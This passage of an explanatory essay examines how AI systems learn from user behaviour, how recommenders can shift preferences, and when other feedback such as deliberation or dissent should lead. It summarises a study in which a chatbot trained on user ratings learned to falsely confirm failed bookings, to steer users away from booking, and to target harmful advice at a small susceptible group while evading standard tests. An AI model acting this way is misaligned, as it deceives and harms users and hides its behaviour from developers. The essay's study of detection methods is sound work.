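| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a contested judgement about which set that is |
| Agreement among all the preferences a person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, so the result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means an empty feed, which is worth zero, the flash sales pass, because the traveller would click four of them with her initial preferences and eighteen with her changed ones. If it means a feed of guides, the flash sales fail, because with her initial preferences she would click ten guides but only four sales.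 In that case, no plan except the guides themselves would pass.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. In the feed example, planning only one month ahead prevents the harm. But a system that plans only a short way ahead also shows clickbait, which earns clicks today and erodes trust later. Planning further ahead may prevent that.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is good. If the system showed the traveller articles about walking holidays instead of flash sales, he might find them dull for a month and then love them. The clicks could be the same as for the flash sales, yet many people would be grateful for the new interest. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems too cautious to do much or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their toy examples show that each objective can fail,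 but not how often it does, and someone may yet find a better objective. However, better data would not remove the difficulty, because their analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes it.

### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

A system can also exploit weaknesses in how people give feedback without changing what they want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed how ratings can mislead a developer. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered personal problems, bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. In each round,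 the team trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. In the booking tests, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A travel assistant trained on ratings given at the end of a chat would have the same incentive, since the traveller may not discover the missing ticket until she reaches the airport.

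In the conversations about personal problems, the team then set up only some users to reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by background information, which in the main experiment implied that they were gullible. The effect persisted when the team removed that hint.

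Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but unreliably. In the booking tests it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before training. The chatbot's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the harm either, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

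Williams and colleagues told the simulated users how to rate, and they concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence of what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but not of how many real users would do so. The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve stronger terms for deeper, lasting changes to what people want, which they did not test.

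### What happens on real platforms

People's preferences change in response to their own choices and to what they see. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An assistant may therefore most influence inexperienced travellers, who also give it the least data.

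Field trials of recommenders mostly measure behaviour, and their results are mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a six-week study in which Liang and Willemsen nudged Spotify users to explore. The extra exploration gradually faded, but some change in the users' listening profiles remained. In another study, a recommender based on recently viewed items made a shop's overall sales less diverse but had no effect on the diversity of individual customers' purchases. That can happen if more people buy the same things. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, customers shown personalised recommendations searched more, clicked more and were more likely to buy than those shown popular items, possibly because they found furniture they already wanted.

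A lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove that users' preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content-moderation campaign for the public good. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. An analyst who looked only at later engagement could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed users' tastes.

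A narrowing feed is also weak evidence that the system has changed a user's preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that recommendations can become biased even when preferences never change. The traveller may still like the guides that the assistant has stopped showing, but can't click on them.

These studies neither establish nor rule out large, lasting changes in what people want. Six weeks is a short time to acquire a taste, and a null result for the variety of purchases is weak evidence about attitudes. The simulations are a good reason to look for such changes, but not a reliable guide to how large they would be in a real service.

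### Asking people which changes they want

The traveller may be able to say whether she would welcome a taste for flash sales or walking holidays. This would be a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They criticise the comparison with random recommendations because it ignores such wishes and so penalises changes that users would welcome. They also distinguish wanting to change a preference from feeling guilty about it, since someone may be embarrassed to love a bad film but not want to stop loving it.

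People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call *preference-change preferences* in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A traveller might be happy to come to love trains by reading about them, but object if the assistant had caused this by hiding cheap flights.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. To do this, it would have to predict the effect on that user. They also admit that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy the new ones. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. Recording a traveller's wishes when she joins would protect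 them from later influence, but it would also stop her from changing her mind, just as relying on her initial preferences would.

Another problem is how much weight to give these wishes. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A traveller who vaguely wishes she liked museums probably doesn't want one on every holiday. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when its results were described as survival rates than as death rates, though the odds were the same. In *Constructive Alignment*, they also propose several general meta-preferences, including coherence and limits on outside influence, but acknowledge that these are not uniquely correct and that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

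### Telling learning from changing

Suppose travellers click 25% of flash sales when a new feed starts and 30% a month later. The feed may have learned which sales each traveller likes, made travellers keener on sales in general, or driven away some who rarely clicked. For example, if half the travellers click 40% of sales and the other half click 10%, the average is 25%. If half of the second group then leaves, the average rises to 30%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

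A randomised trial can separate these explanations. The team gives one group the learning feed and another a fixed feed, and lets no data pass between them. Both groups occasionally see the same *probe items*, a standard set of guides and sales that neither feed selects, shown in random order.

| Explanation | Clicks on items the feed selects | Clicks on probe items |
|---|---|---|
| The feed learned users' preferences | Rise | Stay the same in both groups |
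| The feed changed users' preferences | Usually rise | Change more in one group than in the other |
| Dissatisfied users left | May rise | The average changes, but the same person's clicks do not |

In the example at the start, travellers who had spent a month with the sales feed would click nine in ten of the probe sales, and the others would click two in ten. To check whether people leaving the groups affected this result, the team should compare each traveller's clicks with her own earlier ones and report how many people left each group.

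A gap in probe clicks may still have more than one cause. Travellers in the first group may have learned that sale fares include a bag, which changes their beliefs but not their tastes. Showing everyone the baggage rules and repeating the probes would test this. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that the right response depends on the cause. If people have reached a better-considered view, the developer can give their later answers more weight, but if they are answering erratically, the training method should tolerate noise. Repeating the probes with the fixed-feed group shows how much people's clicks vary even when the system isn't influencing them.

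The team can then test whether a change lasts by giving both groups the same fixed feed for several weeks and repeating the probes. The feed needs to be fixed because an adaptive one could maintain the difference between the groups by continuing to show them different things, as the recommender did after the moderation campaign.

Random checks, like averages, can miss manipulation of a small minority. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. Reviewers should therefore also read the conversations with the highest rewards, because training makes the assistant's replies more like those. They can also send the assistant the same request with different user profiles. Williams and colleagues used this comparison to show how their chatbot treated susceptible people. For example, an assistant shouldn't warn an experienced traveller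 about a 35-minute connection but encourage a trusting one to book it.

If the probes reveal a lasting change, the team can compare it with what travellers said before the trial that they wanted. The team might keep the walking-holiday articles for people who had asked for new ideas and return everyone else to the earlier feed. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. By that standard, a flight-booking program that someone uses three times a year needs much less testing than a feed she opens every day.

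## Deciding when behaviour should not be the main feedback

Preference learning estimates a standard that already exists, at least in one user's head, so there may be nothing to estimate when nobody has decided what the standard should be. Suppose a storm cancels the evening flights, and an airline lets the travel assistant share out 60 seats on the next morning's plane among 180 stranded passengers. The assistant could go by booking date, fare, medical need or lottery. The airline has never made a rule for such cases, and the passengers disagree about what would be fair. All 180 tap "rebook me" within minutes, but the airline can learn from this only that they want seats.

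### Uncertainty about a standard and the absence of one

Dobbe and colleagues base much of their argument on this distinction. They use *normative uncertainty* for unknown features of the environment that a program must learn in order to behave optimally, and *normative indeterminacy* for the lack of any prior standard or consensus for the setting in which the system will work. More bookings reduce uncertainty about how much a traveller minds a six o'clock start, but they don't settle the fair order for the stranded passengers, which is indeterminate.

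Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the assistant starts with a probability of 25% for each of the four rules, and passengers would tap the button whichever rule were fair, the probabilities are still 25% after 180 taps. A poll would be more informative. Suppose 40% favour a lottery, 35% medical need and 25% booking date. The lottery has the most support, but medical need would win a run-off if the booking-date group preferred it to a lottery, so the airline would still have to decide how to count the votes.

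New technology can create such gaps. Gilbert (2021) points out in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that nobody was a jaywalker until cars changed what roads were for. Someone watching pedestrians in 1890 could have learned where people needed to cross, but not who should give way once cars arrived. Gilbert expects self-driving cars to raise similar questions, such as who should pay for which kinds of damage.

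According to Dobbe and colleagues, the habit of treating every gap as uncertainty comes from a philosophical view about vague words. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, at some point it stops being a heap. They pair each of three views about where that point lies with a different kind of feedback.

| View of vagueness | The heap | The matching view of values | Favoured feedback |
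|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains marks the boundary, though nobody knows it | *Metanormativism*: any option is better than, worse than or equal to another, and people lack the information to tell | Preference learning |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world favours one boundary over another | *Value pluralism*: no single scheme can rank all human values | Refusal, meaning the explicit rejection of a specification |
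| Semantic indeterminism | The boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it | *Fuzziness*: communities draw the lines differently | Equitable outcomes, such as smaller gaps between groups |

For the stranded passengers, the first approach would search the data for the right order. The second would let passengers reject automatic rebooking. The third would check, for example, whether wheelchair users got seats as often as everyone else.

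The pairing is looser than the table suggests. A designer can learn from clicks without believing in a hidden reward function, just as someone can count which piles people call heaps without believing in a hidden boundary. Dobbe and colleagues write that fairness research needs both refusal and preference learning, which represents what people seem to want. Their argument is therefore best read as an objection to using behaviour to decide questions that nobody has settled, which still allows designers to collect behaviour as evidence.

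### Dissent, exit and the choice not to build

They most want to add *dissent*, which they define as purposive feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the consensus behind a specification. They take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats dissent as the form of feedback particular to democracies, a sign that a law needs amending or rejecting. A passenger who gives her rebooking two stars is judging a result within the airline's scheme, but she would be disputing the scheme itself if she said that the airline should have sent a second plane.

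Dobbe and colleagues describe a dilemma for each stage of development:

- **Deciding what the system is for.** The team must include enough people to make the decision legitimate and still reach one.
- **Choosing what the model represents.** If the team leaves out medical need, passengers can't argue about its weight. If it includes medical need as a yes-or-no box, someone whose condition doesn't fit the box loses out.
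- **Optimising and testing.** A system can meet its written requirements and still fail in the place where people use it.
- **Running the system.** People need *exit*, a way to leave without penalty, and *voice*, a way to propose changes and get a response.

Exit and voice can partly replace each other. A customer who dislikes the assistant's flight deals can use another app, but a passenger stranded at midnight has nowhere else to go, so she depends on voice. The paper makes the same point about social media platforms that people find hard to leave. If dissent persists and people cannot agree, the paper recommends that developers keep open the option of not designing the system.

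The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of it. It also doesn't specify how much dissent should stop a project, so a company could invite objections and then overrule them all. Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal can lead to anything fairer without other kinds of feedback. If the passengers reject automatic rebooking, for example, a clerk still has to decide which of the 180 people get the 60 seats.

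### Behaviour that is scarce or improper to record

Even where a standard exists, Dobbe and colleagues see two practical limits on learning it from behaviour. The first is that people may make the relevant choice too rarely. For example, most people never choose between two offers of a donated organ.

The second is that people may object to being recorded, or to attempts to steer what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning needs detailed observation of behaviour, which may violate privacy norms. The assistant could estimate a traveller's dislike of early starts more accurately if it read her messages and tracked when her phone was still at night, but she might reasonably prefer a few bad suggestions to being monitored this way.

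European law restricts some of these practices. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, and it prohibits platform designs that deceive or manipulate users. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A countdown clock that costs a traveller €20 probably doesn't do enough harm to fall under this ban, so a designer who wants travellers' trust needs a stricter rule.

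Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list biases that do not shrink as a sample grows. One arises when the sampled population differs from the population of interest. If passengers who need assistance phone a helpline instead of using the app, even ten million taps in the app will contain no information about them. Another arises when the data omits something that influenced people's choices, such as the employer's travel rules that made the traveller in an earlier example look thrifty. Rodemann and colleagues also warn of *reflexivity*, meaning that people react to the conclusions others draw from observing them. Once passengers learn that the fastest tap wins a seat, some will install a program that taps for them.

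### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They attribute four assumptions to much of the field:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
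3. A system serves one person well by satisfying her preferences.
4. A system serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

Their main objection to the first assumption is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out. Suppose two travellers always take the train to Paris, one because of aircraft emissions and the other because flying makes her ill. If the railway goes on strike, the first may welcome a coach, but a coach may make the second as ill as a plane does. An assistant that knows only their identical bookings can't predict this difference.

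The fourth assumption is a problem in the example of the stranded passengers. Suppose five of them need seats for medical reasons. If they get priority, each of the other 175 has a 31% chance of a seat (55/175). Under a pure lottery, everyone has a 33% chance. If the passengers voted for their own interests, the lottery would win by 175 to 5, even though each of the 175 would gain only two percentage points and each of the five would lose a guaranteed seat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight, or even a veto, to the people most affected. They give the example of a chatbot that could write copyrighted short stories, which most users would enjoy but copyright holders might have a right to block.

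They propose that a system should meet standards for its role, negotiated by the people concerned, instead of being guided by preferences. A good assistant admits what it doesn't know about a user's wishes, helps the user choose without pretending that a hard choice has a best answer, and avoids harming others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information for doing its job.

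The proposal leaves part of the difficulty unresolved, because people also disagree about what a good assistant would do. Nobody has yet shown that negotiation would produce workable standards for a product with millions of users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that reward functions can be appropriate in narrow settings where people willingly trade one value against another, such as travel planning. Their objection therefore barely applies to the assistant's estimates of h and e, the prices a traveller puts on an hour of travel and an early start.

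Even one traveller can't always rank options on a single scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Dobbe and colleagues draw on, calls two options *on a par* if they matter about equally but differ greatly in kind, and neither is better than the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The usual check is the *small improvement test*. If the two holidays were exactly equal, cutting the price of the Lisbon trip by €20 should make it the favourite. If the traveller still has no preference, the holidays weren't equal.

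A choice model can't represent this result. With the earlier price weight of 0.0347 per euro, a €20 discount should raise Lisbon's share of her choices from 50% to 67%. If the share stays near 50%, the fitted model implies that she barely cares about money when she picks a city, or that she picks carelessly. The designer can't easily rule out either explanation from her bookings, though asking her might help.

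Wang argues that standard methods for pursuing several goals at once also fail to recognise hard choices. A weighted sum always produces a winner or an exact tie. The alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this mixes hard choices with easy ones. The list would include both a €30 trip to a town she dislikes and a €40 trip to a city she loves. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices only seem hard because people lack information, and Wang doesn't try to refute them. The dispute matters little for Lisbon and Barcelona, since Wang thinks picking one at random is fine, but it matters more when the options are a risky operation and a shorter life without it.

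Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from one person to groups with different interests. This can blur the difference between indecision within a person and conflict between people. If each stranded passenger has a firm view about the fair order, they need a procedure for settling their conflict more than help in making up their minds.

Rodemann and colleagues offer a different replacement for observed behaviour, *prescriptive alignment*, which trains or adjusts a system to follow axioms that people state in advance. One such axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People tend to accept this rule but break it when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues describe a questioning method that infers whatever follows from earlier answers instead of asking about it, so the final ranking can't contain a cycle.

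However, consistency alone doesn't make the ranking right. The traveller in an earlier example chose the 07:00 flight over the 07:40, the 07:40 over the 08:20, and the 08:20 over the 07:00. If the assistant asks only the first two questions, it infers that she likes the 07:00 best. If it asks only the last two, it infers the 07:40, and if it asks only the first and last, the 08:20. The result depends on which two questions it asks, and she never learns that her answers conflict.

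Rodemann and colleagues' experimental evidence is also weaker than it looks. They compared two rules by which GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, could pick its next word. One rule scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the other on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second rule's text for coherence 66% of the time and for fluency 59% of the time. This is a good reason not to equate quality with resemblance to human writing. But the researchers used people's choices to show this, so the result also illustrates how useful such choices are. They accept that observed behaviour can improve prediction at low cost, and favour using it to correct a system after release.

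### Replies in defence of behaviour

Defenders of learning from behaviour can answer that speech, protest and refusal are behaviour too. Russell's definition includes commands and requests, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the exponential choice model to ordinary sentences. The model can also assign a probability to a passenger's choice to refuse automatic rebooking rather than accept it.

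This reply works when refusal is treated as evidence of preferences, but not when it is a right. Suppose 2% of travellers forbid the assistant to read their calendars and 98% leave the permission on. A program that chooses the single setting with the highest average reward would probably read everyone's calendar. A right to opt out protects the 2% however much the others gain. Also, a program can learn only about the possibilities its designers gave it. If its reward function covers only fares, hours and early starts, it can't represent a traveller's complaint that the assistant should not be reading their calendar. Someone has to treat the complaint as dissent and add the missing term.

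A second reply is that the assistant can stay uncertain about which of the four rules to apply to the stranded passengers, and ask before acting. This works well for a single traveller, as the earlier calculations on booking or asking showed. With 180 people, someone must also decide whose answer counts. Averaging over the four rules doesn't avoid the problem, because the assistant must weight each rule, and choosing the weights is part of the decision nobody has made. Staying uncertain is still valuable, since it can stop the assistant from imposing an order by default.

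The third reply seems the strongest. People who deliberate need to know what others want, and those who attend a meeting are rarely typical. A consultation on a Tuesday evening may attract frequent flyers and miss parents with small children, which is the sampling problem that Rodemann and colleagues find in behavioural data. Records of what passengers did after past cancellations could correct for this. They might show that many families turned down seats on separate planes. Dobbe and colleagues can accept this use of records, because behaviour is then one input to a decision that people make openly.

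### How far behaviour leads in practice

Dobbe and colleagues' 2021 claim was about a research agenda, and they cite only one paper in that sentence, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016). Whether behaviour is the main feedback in AI more widely depends on the kind of system.

Behaviour is clearly the main feedback in recommender systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommenders aim to show users whatever they are most likely to engage with, presuming that this is what users find most rewarding. The Twitter and Facebook rankings examined earlier used the same approach, despite the evidence that what users engage with can differ from what they want on reflection.

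For language models, by contrast, almost every team that learns from human feedback trains on explicit comparisons. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on training these models, calls inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from the usual practice. The paid annotators who make the comparisons often follow pages of written instructions. OpenAI's instructions for its 2022 model InstructGPT, for example, explained how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that such annotators mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard, rather than report what they would want for themselves.

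Other training signals do not need a human choice for each example. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a test on code. It can also build comparisons automatically. For example, it can prompt a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lowercase letters, then mark the answer that follows the instruction as better. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned reasoning from similar rule-based rewards. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions.

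| System | What mainly sets the training target | Role of users' own behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Leading |
| Route planning in Google Maps | Drivers' trips, starting from hand-set penalties | Leading |
| General chatbots | Annotators' comparisons, written principles, AI feedback, checkable tasks | Supplementary |
| Cursor's code editor | Accepted and rejected suggestions for Tab; simulated tasks, then users' reactions, for Composer | Leading for Tab, a later stage for Composer |

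Developers' documents broadly fit this picture. OpenAI said it added the thumbs-up reward in its sycophantic GPT-4o update to a primary reward. It also publishes the Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave. But Lambert warns that outsiders can't check how closely a trained model follows such a document, because the companies keep their training data private. We therefore can't measure how much each signal contributes to a leading model.

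The evidence from research papers is similarly mixed. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on aligning language systems with social expectations. They placed 75 (27%) in a group where alignment means combining and optimising preferences, usually through ratings. This share is only a rough guide, because their search terms included "preferences" and "feedback", which would have raised it, while papers they grouped under safety or fairness may also involve training on preference data. *Constructive Alignment* still describes much of the safety literature in 2026 as inferring preferences "from behavior or feedback", which covers annotators' verdicts as well as clicks.

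If preference learning means watching what users do, Dobbe and colleagues' claim thus describes recommenders well but general chatbots poorly. It fits chatbots much better if preference learning also includes annotators' comparisons, though it still leaves out checkable tasks and written principles. The success of Cursor's live training suggests that users' reactions may become more important in products with enough traffic.

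### Choosing feedback by the type of gap

The public system for allocating donated livers in the United States, which Wang discusses, makes the differences between gaps easier to see. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients more equal access across regions, but longer transport damages the organs and costs more. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical registry data to simulate hundreds of policies, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They compared the policies on deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were.

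In an invented example, policy X leads to 1,000 deaths and a regional gap of 10 points, Y to 1,020 deaths and 5 points, and Z to 1,030 deaths and 8 points. These figures are enough to rule out Z, because Y is better on both counts, but choosing between X and Y means deciding whether halving the gap justifies 20 more deaths. Bertsimas and colleagues left that choice to policymakers. Records of past transplants could not have settled it, because they reflect whatever policy was in force at the time.

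The table suggests which feedback should lead for each type of gap.

| Type of gap | What should lead | Travel assistant | Liver allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard exists, and people often act on it | Observed behaviour, checked against what they say | How much a frequent flyer would pay to avoid an early start | Which offered livers a transplant centre is likely to accept |
| A standard exists, but behaviour is scarce | Direct questions, with population data as a starting point | A new customer's dislike of early starts | How much risk a patient would accept to avoid a longer wait |
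| Someone can check the answer | Tests, measurements and written rules | Whether the fare includes a bag | Whether blood types match, and how transport time affects survival |
| Recording would be intrusive or invite manipulation | Voluntary answers and settings | Tiredness inferred from private messages | Reliability inferred from a patient's online activity |
| Two options are on a par for one person | A clear comparison, and her own choice | Lisbon or Barcelona | A riskier liver now or a better one later |
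| Many people are affected, and no standard exists | Deliberation that includes those most affected, a published rule and a route for appeals | The order for the stranded passengers | Deaths weighed against equal access |
| Affected people reject the system itself | A pause, a real opt-out or a decision not to build | Automatic rebooking | Automatic ranking without medical review |

When a gap fits several rows, the designer should start with the lowest of them. Estimating how quickly passengers accept an automatic rebooking makes little sense if they object to a program deciding at all.

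A gap can also move up the table once there is a standard for settling it. Suppose the airline consults passengers and disability groups, then publishes a rule that puts medical need first and uses a lottery for the rest. Behaviour then becomes useful again. Some passengers would gladly take a hotel room and fly a day later, and their choices after earlier cancellations could help the assistant decide whom to ask first.
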